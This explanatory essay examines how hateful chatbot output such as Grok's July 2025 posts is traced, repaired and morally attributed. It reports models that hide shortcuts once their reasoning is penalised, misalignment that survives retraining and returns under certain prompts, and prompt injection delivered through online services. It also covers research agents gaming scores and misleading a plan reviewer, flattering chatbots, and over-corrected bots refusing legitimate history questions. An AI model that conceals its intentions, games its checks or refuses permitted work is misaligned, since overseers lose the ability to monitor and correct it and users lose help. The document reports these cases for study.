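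Grok's posts of July 2025 caused no known death or injury and would not meet any of these definitions. The case for reporting would be strongest if a chatbot's hateful posts led someone to commit violence. A state could then argue that the developer had lost control of the model and that this had caused an injury, but it would have to prove both.

The laws also fit emergent harm poorly because they focus on the model. Only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations have to report, so a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model does not. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially. New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

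The Illinois audit is the strongest check in the three laws, because the auditor sees unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. But the auditor checks only whether a large developer follows its published plan for catastrophic risks and the related disclosure rules, so a company could pass even if its chatbot posts hate speech. All three laws require developers to publish a way to contact them when they release a new frontier model, which gives a user who sees a hateful reply somewhere to report it.

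## How a harmful output is traced to its causes

When a chatbot posts hate speech, the company's repair can make the cause harder to trace. After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI removed the deprecated code and, in a statement quoted by Engadget, said it had "refactored the entire system", meaning it had reorganised the software. To reproduce the posts after that, an engineer would have needed a saved copy of the old system.

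### Evidence for a replay

An investigator replays an incident by giving the same model the same text under the same conditions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and make them available to investigators on request. For a chatbot on a public platform, the useful records would include these:

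| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a change to the model changed the replies |
| The full prompt as the model received it | Whether upstream code added anything to the published instructions |
| The thread and search results as they stood at the time | What the model read before users or websites edited or deleted it |
| Tool calls and the model's written reasoning | How the model used what it read |
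| Filter version, score and threshold | Whether the filter ran, and how it rated the reply |

Public incident databases rarely contain such records. Companies contribute to them voluntarily, and the reports usually leave out sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning. That reasoning can also mislead an investigator. Ezell and colleagues cite a study in which developers who penalised a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide its intentions.

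In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing records hinder the tracing of failures. They collected 220 failed runs of three agent systems and had an AI agent read the logs to find the component and the step responsible. With complete logs, it named the right component 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent of the time. Without the components' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. A company that saves only its chatbot's replies has the same problem, because it can see that a reply was hateful but not what input the model had received.

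Even a record that looks complete may not reproduce the incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and compared the results with the original run. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The simulation used a fixed sequence of numbers to produce the random failures, and the saved states did not record the program's position in that sequence. Once the researchers saved that position as well, every copy matched the original.

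The experiment used a scripted program in place of a language model, so it does not show how often replays of a chatbot go wrong. A company that rents its model from another provider may be unable to replay a conversation exactly. It then has to run the conversation many times and compare how often the harm occurs.

### Removing one component

Ablation means removing one component and measuring how the output changes. xAI said that "multiple ablations and experiments" on Grok's restored instructions led it to the three lines it blamed. If removing a line stops the hateful replies while everything else stays the same, that line contributed to them, at least in combination with the rest.

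A finished log records only what occurred together, so it cannot show what caused a harmful output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an example in a collection of attacks on AI agents. In 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the harmful text reached the agent in a response from an online service. This does not show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6 per cent of the test tasks delivered the text that way. After adjustment, the data showed no clear difference between services and local files.

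Engineers also have to allow for chance when they run an ablation. If removing a line cuts hateful replies from 30 per cent to 6 per cent, 100 runs of each version will normally reveal the difference. If the rate falls from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, an engineer needs about 47,000 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Replaying the threads in which the chatbot turned hateful takes far fewer runs, since the rate there should be much higher.

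Deleting a line from a prompt also shortens the prompt, and that alone might change the replies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore describe a placebo control, which replaces the line with harmless text of the same length. Another control keeps the words but changes who appears to have written them. They cite an experiment in which models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when researchers attributed it to a different source. An engineer at xAI could use the same method to find out whether Grok kept returning to "Steinberg" because users had mentioned her or because Grok itself had.

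A replay cannot measure some effects. If an engineer deletes Grok's first hateful post from a saved thread, the replies it provoked from users remain. The engineer would have to restart the conversation from before the post to measure its full effect, but no one can reproduce how the users would have responded without it.

xAI's explanation of the July posts gives no rates for Grok with and without each line, and does not say whether the company removed the lines singly or together. These details matter a great deal when components interact.

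### An invented example with three factors

Suppose a chatbot gives hateful replies in 30 per cent of test runs when three factors are present. Factor A is an instruction to mirror the tone of the conversation, B is a hateful thread, and C is the lack of an output filter. The engineers test every combination:

| Factors present | Hateful replies |
|---|---|
| None, A only, B only, C only, or A and C | 0% |
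| A and B | 12% |
| B and C | 6% |
| A, B and C | 30% |

None of the three factors raises the rate of harmful outputs on its own, so an engineer who added them one at a time would conclude that none was at fault. Removing them one at a time from the full system makes each look responsible for most of the harm. The rate starts at 30 percent and falls by 24 points without the instruction, by 30 without the thread, and by 18 when the company adds a filter. These reductions add up to 72 points, more than the original rate, because the factors produce much of the harm jointly and the sum counts that joint harm several times.

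xAI's finding is open to more than one reading for the same reason. Three "main culprits" could be three lines that each produce hate speech without the others, or three lines that produce it only together. In the second case, deleting any one of them would have been enough.

The Shapley value is a way to divide a joint effect so that the shares add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. An engineer switches the factors on one after another and records how many points each one adds. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

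| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| B, C, A | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **10** | **13** | **7** |

The general formula for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, S is a set of factors that does not include i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the rate of hateful replies when only those factors are present. The sum covers every possible S. For the instruction, only B alone and B with C contribute to the sum.

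φ_A = 1/6 × (12 − 0) + 1/3 × (30 − 6) = 2 + 8 = 10

The thread has the largest share, 13 of the 30 points, but a larger share doesn't mean more fault. The people who wrote it may never have heard of the chatbot. The company chose to let the chatbot answer strangers' threads, told it to mirror their tone and didn't add a filter. The missing filter has the smallest share, yet leaving it out could still be the worst decision anyone made. A court that divides damages can also consider how each party behaved, which the formula doesn't measure.

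The shares also depend on which factors the engineers list. They might add the model as a fourth factor, because a safer model would never have produced a hateful reply in any of these tests. The shares would then be 7 for the instruction, 9 for the thread, 5 for the missing filter and 9 for the model. The company's prompt now looks less important, although the incident is the same. Each extra factor also doubles the number of combinations to test, so for a long list an engineer would have to estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

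### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

The Shapley value divides up a rate. Lawyers and philosophers more often ask whether a particular thing caused a particular outcome, which they call actual causation. The obvious test is whether the outcome would have occurred without it. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses an election with 11 voters to show where this test fails. If a candidate wins 6–5, he needed all six of his votes, so each of those voters passes the test as a cause. If he wins 11–0, he would have won without any one voter's support, so the test implies that nobody caused his victory.

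They therefore use a broader definition, which Joseph Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, a vote is a cause if the result would have depended on it after some change in the other votes. Further conditions exclude false causes. For example, if two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the second throw is not a cause, even though it would have broken the bottle a moment later.

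Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people must switch sides before one vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. The degrees need not add up to 1, because several people can each be fully decisive.

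In the invented example, suppose the outcome is that the chatbot gives any hateful replies. Removing the thread prevents this, so the thread has a degree of 1. Removing the instruction still leaves a hateful-reply rate of 6 per cent. The instruction becomes decisive only after one other change, the company adding a filter, so its degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the missing filter also has a degree of 1/2.

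Now suppose the company defines the failure as hateful replies in more than 10 per cent of runs. Without the instruction the rate is 6 per cent, which is not a failure, so the instruction's degree rises to 1. With a filter the rate is still 12 per cent, and no change to the other factors would make the filter decisive, so the missing filter has a degree of 0 and is not a cause. A company could get this result just by choosing a convenient threshold.

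Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two reasonable descriptions of the same events can lead to different conclusions about what caused them. He considers this an advantage, because it makes people argue about which description is better, as they already do in court. An analysis can also identify only causes that are included in the description. If the description leaves out smoking, the analysis cannot show that smoking caused a patient's lung cancer. Similarly, an engineer who only tests the effect of removing lines from a prompt can trace the harm only to those lines, and would miss a weakness from training like the one Solomon Messing suspected in Grok.

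Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use a graph to map the causal links between developers, fine-tuners, deployers, users and AI systems. They would treat a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care people had taken. The graph would therefore include evidence about conduct as well as causes, but someone would still have to decide what to include.

Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame adds what a person could have known. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations that the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed:

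degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation) × (probability of that situation)

Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A person's degree of blame can be calculated from what they believed or from what they should have believed. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect has a degree of blame of 0 based on his own beliefs, but a high one if he should have read the literature. The same applies to the engineer who wrote the tone instruction. With a filter running, the instruction produces hateful replies only if the chatbot encounters a hateful thread. If the engineer believed that a filter was running and saw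 a 5 per cent chance of such threads, the degree of blame is 0.05. If anyone running a public chatbot should have been certain that it would encounter such threads, the degree of blame is 1.

This is still narrower than fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and say that moral judgement seems to need both. The formula also cannot determine what the engineer should have known.

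### Tracing behaviour to training documents

An engineer can delete a line from a prompt and rerun the model within seconds, but deleting a document from the pre-training data means retraining the model from scratch, which is rarely affordable. Researchers therefore look for documents that seem related to the behaviour, though Vetter and colleagues show that such a relation can prove little about its cause.

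Researchers fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice. They then chose 126 features whose activity had changed and whose descriptions, such as deception or sarcasm, suggested a link to misbehaviour. When they strengthened these features one by one in the original models, only about a fifth caused misbehaviour, so this test gave no evidence that the rest were causes. The size of the change in a feature's activity did not predict its effect.

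For the rest, the evidence of causation is good. Adjusting features in models that were already misaligned also reduced the share of misaligned answers, in one case from 27.5 per cent to 1.25 per cent.

The researchers then searched a million web documents for the origin of 23 harmful features. The text that activated these features most strongly included fan pages about villains and blog posts full of mockery, but this does not by itself show that the models learned their bad behaviour there.

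Fine-tuning on the documents made the relevant feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the search had found text related to the feature. But the documents did not reliably reproduce the behaviour. Even after another model rewrote them as answers to questions, fine-tuning on them made at most 4.6 per cent of a model's answers misaligned.

Question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote based on the documents worked better, reaching 10.4 per cent in one comparison, against 4.0 per cent for pairs based on randomly chosen documents. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the format or the model's writing style.

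The failure does not prove that the documents were harmless in pre-training, when a model trains on far more text and learns differently. The researchers did not know whether the four models had been trained on these pages, because the developers have not published their training data. They used the million documents as a substitute, and they describe their attribution as correlational. They could not afford a direct test, which would add or remove such documents during pre-training.

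A training document's resemblance to a harmful output is weak evidence that the document caused it. If an investigator finds a forum post that reads like a chatbot's antisemitic reply, they learn what kind of text might have taught the model to write it. But the model might have written the same reply without that post, because it was trained on thousands like it.

### Finding the failing agent

When several agents work together, the log of one task can contain dozens of messages, and an early mistake may cause no visible damage until much later. Researchers have tried to automate the search for the mistake by giving the log to a language model and asking which agent failed and at which step. They test this method, called failure attribution, on failed runs already labelled with the agent and step responsible. Most of these runs failed at tasks such as research and programming, so the results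 are only a rough guide to tracing hate speech to its causes.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on short logs, which average 9 steps, and long ones, which average 29. Three of the best results were as follows:

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
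|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The models usually identify the right agent, but on long logs they choose the wrong step more than half the time. The percentages come from only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the differences between these models are weak evidence that one is better than another. Opus 5 gave 10 correct answers on the 28 long logs, so its true accuracy on such logs could be anywhere from about 21 to 54 per cent.

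Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the failure than appears in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input, to identify the failing step. With one small Qwen model, the probe identified the right step in 48 per cent of the short logs, while the model's answers were right in at most 14 per cent.

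Much higher scores have come from tests on artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, which its creators made by replaying part of a successful run and then injecting one error, so the cause is known with certainty. That is hard to achieve any other way. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that found the exact step in 91 per cent of the injected failures they tested, but in 27 per cent of natural failures from the collection by Chen and colleagues.

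Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, offer a likely explanation for the gap. Their classifier reads the reasoning at each step separately, so it cannot check whether a claim contradicts an earlier one. In the two *Who&When Pro* systems that record reasoning, it still found 95 to 100 per cent of the injected errors, apparently from their wording. In one of these systems, the injection also left no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning identified that step 99.7 per cent of the time.

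Models that Xu and Gao trained on this system's labels scored almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. On one common measure in another benchmark, blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for GPT-4.1. A company choosing an attribution tool by its benchmark score should therefore test it on natural failures before buying it.

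Tracing a failure is difficult partly because experts disagree about which step caused it. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs and disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks that starting with code was reasonable. In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a single correct answer understate models' ability, because a model may lose marks for an answer that a competent engineer would accept. They suggest collecting several explanations and first repairing the steps that people agree are faulty.

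Rerunning the system helps a little. When Chen and colleagues let their AI investigator restart failed runs to test its hypotheses, it found the step that caused the failure 33 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent.

Chen and colleagues' labels also depend on what each component was supposed to do. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, they attribute the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. This rule is sensible for deciding what to repair, but it makes the causal label depend on a judgement about each component's duties. Someone applying it to a chatbot would attribute a hateful reply to the filter that should have caught it, however much the prompt and the thread had contributed.

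## How the behaviour is corrected

A company whose chatbot has started posting hate speech usually has to act before it knows the cause. The fastest remedies stop the output without fixing the cause, while slower ones change the model. The times below are approximate, except for the GPT-4o rollback.

| Remedy | What it changes | Time needed | Main cost | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
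| Suspension | Whether the public gets replies at all | Minutes | The service itself | Every cause |
| Prompt edit | The standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Unpredictable effects on other answers | The model's weaknesses and the hostile threads |
| Output filter | Which replies reach the public | Minutes for a new threshold, weeks for a new classifier | Harmless replies that it blocks | The model and its instructions |
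| Rollback | The version of the model or software in use | About a day for GPT-4o | The newer version's improvements | The process that produced the faulty version |
| Re-training | The model's weights | Hours in a small experiment, weeks for a public model | Computing, staff time and fresh testing | Behaviour tied to situations that the new training leaves out |
| Change to internal activity | The model's activations as it writes | Immediate, once researchers know which feature to change | Some incoherent replies | The weights and the training data |

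### Stopping the output

Suspending a chatbot works whatever the cause of its behaviour, which is why xAI and Microsoft both resorted to it. xAI stopped Grok's public replies but left private chat running. This was a reasonable compromise if the hate speech depended on public threads, but risky if the fault lay in the model. Suspension also doesn't remove what a chatbot has already published. Jokes about MechaHitler stayed on the web, and a week later Grok 4 found one and gave "MechaHitler" as its surname.

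A developer can edit a model's prompt without taking the service offline. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from Grok's published prompt on 8 July 2025, and OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late on the Sunday after the flattering GPT-4o update, to reduce the harm while it prepared a rollback. An edit takes almost no work, but it is effective only to the extent that the model follows it. It can also change answers on subjects it was not meant to affect, as successive versions of Grok's prompt did.

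An output filter stops the hateful posts it blocks from influencing later replies, a cause that a prompt edit may miss. Grok's first hateful post became part of the context for its next reply, and a filter that blocked the first post would have kept it out of that context. The model would still have tended to write such posts, however. A filter that catches 95 per cent of hateful replies lets 5 through if the model writes 100 of them a day, and 250 if it writes 5,000.

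### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI spread its rollback over about a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It could do this without knowing which of its training changes had caused the flattery, because it was returning to an older version whose behaviour it already knew from public use. That experience was better evidence than any new test could have supplied in a day. The rollback also removed the update's intended improvements.

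A rollback leaves the training process as it was, so the next update could have made the model flatter users again. OpenAI therefore also changed how it approves updates. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when metrics are good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before release.

xAI's repair was more of a rebuild. The company removed the deprecated code, reorganised the software around it and published the new system prompt. This dealt with the route by which old instructions had reached the model, but xAI kept the irreverent persona. The episode is also a warning about partial rollbacks. Instructions that xAI had once used on purpose came back into a system that had changed since, and an old component can behave differently alongside new ones.

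### Re-training on good examples

If the fault lies in the model, a developer can fine-tune it again on good data. Wang and colleagues did this with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 200 examples of secure code suppressed the misalignment on their main test. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

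The repair was less complete across a wider range of misbehaviour, where every kind became less frequent but some had not returned to their original level by the end of training. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that unrelated good data mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading, while data from the original subject reverses more of the original training. A developer that has traced the cause can therefore repair the model more fully than one that only adds polite conversation.

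Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can survive such a repair without showing up in ordinary tests. They fine-tuned misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that required answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data. With this prompt, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

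That residue is small, and later training on good data removed most of the problem. Diluting the bad data was much less effective. When insecure code made up 90 per cent of the training set and good conversation the rest, at most 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned, but the coding prompt raised the figure to 25 per cent. The diluted model looks about as safe as the re-trained one on the usual test, but with the coding prompt it gives misaligned answers about 60 times as often, and these are not confined to code.

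The equivalent risk for a public chatbot is that a company retrains and tests it on civil conversation, then returns it to hostile threads.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop bad behaviour from spreading during training. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that requests or permits the behaviour, and leaves it out when the public uses the model. For example, if some coding tasks accidentally reward cheating and the prompt says that cheating is allowed, a model that cheats is acting within its instructions. By Bayes' rule, its answers are then weaker evidence of a harmful persona, because an ordinary, obedient assistant would be about as likely to give them as a dishonest one.

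Anthropic uses the technique to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and others in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, but their own experiments are less encouraging. They repeated the experiment with the 90 facts about Hitler, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

Models trained without that instruction called themselves Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when asked their name in the dataset's special format. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most 1 per cent of the time. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, the successfully inoculated models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Many also did so when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only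 with prompts very similar to it.

In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The inoculation worked when the model was tested without a system prompt, but several harmless prompts brought the misalignment back. One of the most effective was almost identical to two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts, one about offending people who are politically correct and one about reflecting the tone of the post. The same prompt caused no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code. Nothing suggests that Grok had been trained in this way. Still, an instruction that is safe in one model can be dangerous in another, and deleting it may leave a weakness that some other instruction will trigger.

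The hidden misalignment shrank when the training resembled Anthropic's more closely. After GPT-4.1 was trained with inoculation on deliberately wrong trivia answers, putting the instruction back made 21.6 per cent of its answers misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning reduced the figure from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, the setting in which MacDiarmid and others succeeded.

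### Corrections that backfire

Punishing a model for writing about bad behaviour in its reasoning may reduce mentions of the behaviour without reducing the behaviour itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61 per cent. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

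If those signs are a fair count, the number of shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably made the model mention them less often.

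When a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, the change may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor again in three models that had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained against a monitor.

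False corrections carry a different risk. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training a model to assert what it still represents as false can misalign it. This might happen if a company trained its chatbot to deny antisemitic posts it had made, in order to end an embarrassing topic of conversation. Training the chatbot to give an accurate account is safer.

Over-correction is more common and easier to recognise. A chatbot that refuses every question about Jews, race or Nazism would get a perfect score on a hate-speech test, but it couldn't help a pupil studying the Holocaust or an employee who wants to know whether a colleague's remark was racist. Filters can have the same effect, since a detector like the one Becker and colleagues tested also flags many harmless texts about identity groups. The people who most need to discuss hatred are often its targets, so a clumsy correction would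 do much of its harm to them.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering a model to weaken a persona feature can also suppress the misbehaviour that the feature causes. Vetter and colleagues found that strengthening features that the bad training had suppressed could work about as well. But weakening the features that most readily cause misbehaviour does not always correct it. In Google's Gemma 2 and a Qwen model, weakening the most powerful of these features did not work across all three kinds of bad training data (medical, legal and security advice).

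Steering takes effect at once, although finding the right feature can take a research team a long time. It also makes some answers worse. Wang and colleagues allowed up to one incoherent answer in ten, which is tolerable in an experiment but not in a public chatbot. A deployer that rents its model usually has to ask the developer to do the steering. Because the weights stay the same, the misbehaviour can return as soon as the developer stops.

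### Automated repair

Re-training is slow partly because a researcher has to propose a method, run it and check for side effects, often many times. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents did this work at Anthropic. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to make small open models less prone to ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy, obedience to jailbreaks and social bias. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each for about half an hour on one chip and shared the results.

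The team scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each of several tests:

improvement on a test = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these improvements, so a method scored zero if it made no improvement on one of the tests. For example, a repair that achieves 60 per cent of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40 per cent. This scoring discourages narrow fixes. The precaution seems justified, because methods that the agents developed against a single test did not generalise.

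The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, the team collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

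The team found 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated the tests, and some tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result.

The main limit for emergent harm is that the agents need a test to improve against. They could not have fixed ChatGPT's flattery before release, because no launch test measured flattery. The team did not check whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and it checked for damage only to mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following.

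An early trial on a much stronger model gave promising results. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an alignment test, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The team rejected any repair that made the model refuse more harmless requests or detect more often that it was being tested. The same conditions would be sensible for a hate-speech repair.

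### Evidence that a repair has worked

An engineer can start by replaying the saved threads on both the old and repaired versions. If the old version gives hateful replies in 30 per cent of runs and the repaired version gives none in 300, the repaired version's true rate on those threads is very likely below 1 per cent. If the old version also gives none, the replay has failed to recreate the incident, and the result doesn't show that the repair worked.

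A repair may fit the threads used to design it too closely, so people who did not design it should write new ones to test it. A company can remove an offensive answer by blocking the exact phrase that produced it. When Google's AI Overviews stopped giving racist advice about being alone with an African, an outsider who repeated the search could not tell whether Google had changed the system or only blocked the query. Rephrasing the search or asking about other nationalities would be a better test than repeating it.

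Testers also need prompts that resemble the data behind the fault. If 0.41 per cent of answers are misaligned with a coding prompt, testers need about 730 such answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Thousands of answers to ordinary questions might include none. Dubiński and colleagues warn that testers are unlikely to guess the right prompts without knowing the bad data. A developer with access to the training set can therefore check a repair far better than an outside auditor without it.

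A second set of tests should contain legitimate questions about hatred, with the results broken down by group. If hateful replies fall from 30 per cent to zero but refusals of history questions rise from 2 per cent to 40, the correction has created a new fault. The public would learn more if the company published both sets of figures than from a new system prompt, although a company that expects a lawsuit may worry about how a court would use evidence that it later repaired the system. The tests cover only threads that somebody chose, so even after good results the chatbot should return to public threads gradually, starting with a small share, while people read its replies in the most hostile ones.

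## Whether anyone is morally responsible

A company can trace a hateful reply to its causes and repair the system without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. Everyone who contributed may have acted reasonably. Some philosophers expect learning machines to cause more and more harm that is nobody's fault.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The best-known version of this worry comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). With one step that he takes for granted written out, the argument runs:

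1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning system lack that control and foresight for some of what it does.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot deserve blame either.
4. For some harmful outputs, therefore, nobody deserves blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists control and foresight among the conditions for blame that most accounts share. Matthias argues that makers and operators lack both. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that tells the operator what the machine will do, and this transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

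Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine knows what it will do once it has adapted to its surroundings. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. It also could not have removed such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error.

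Like Matthias's lift, Tay kept learning while in use. Grok's model does not learn from a thread in this way, but Matthias's point partly applies because strangers' posts still influence its replies. Although xAI did not control which words Grok would write under a given post, it controlled whether Grok answered strangers at all, what instructions it received and when to switch it off. That is enough control for blame. Similarly, an owner who lets a dog that is known to bite run loose in a playground is to blame if it bites someone, even though the owner does not control its jaws.

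The same applies to foresight. Nobody at xAI could have predicted the remark about the surname Steinberg. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's specific act, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

Matthias rejects statistical foresight in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors, but blame does not depend on such a guarantee. A company that knows how often its chatbot's replies are hateful can estimate how many hateful ones it will publish tomorrow. Even without knowing which ones they will be, it can decide whether that number is acceptable, add a filter or stop the service. Similarly, a factory owner whose smoke makes people ill is not excused by not knowing which neighbours will fall ill.

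Makers of chatbots cannot control or foresee the particular words a chatbot produces, but they can usually control and foresee the risk of harmful ones. Their inability to control or foresee the words shows at most that nobody is to blame for choosing them. Someone may still be to blame for exposing people to them if the risk was unreasonable.

### Many hands

Large organisations had a related problem long before machine learning. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands: it is hard to hold any official morally responsible for a government's decisions because many officials contribute to them in many ways. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or by blaming everyone together, but Thompson thinks both distort responsibility. He prefers to examine what each person contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under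 compulsion.

Suppose three employees build a chatbot. One leaves the output filter off because the bot only answers private questions. Another tells it to match the user's tone, believing the filter is on. A third later connects it to public threads, assuming colleagues have checked the rest. The bot then posts hate speech, although each decision looked harmless to the person who made it.

Any of the three could say that someone else would have done the same. Thompson rejects this excuse because if it cleared one person it would clear the others too, and nobody would be responsible for what they did together. He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. In this case, there is a clear answer to who connected the bot to public threads without checking the filter, but not to who caused the hate speech.

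*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses a ferry disaster to distinguish the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap. The Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. This was a problem of many hands because several people were responsible and it was hard to work out who was responsible for what, and how much. In a responsibility gap, an investigator who knew everything would still find nobody to blame, so better records can solve only the problem of many hands.

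By this test, Grok's posts of July 2025 look mostly like a case of many hands. The public does not know who at xAI kept the deprecated instructions, who wrote the update that restored them or who approved it, but the company could presumably find out.

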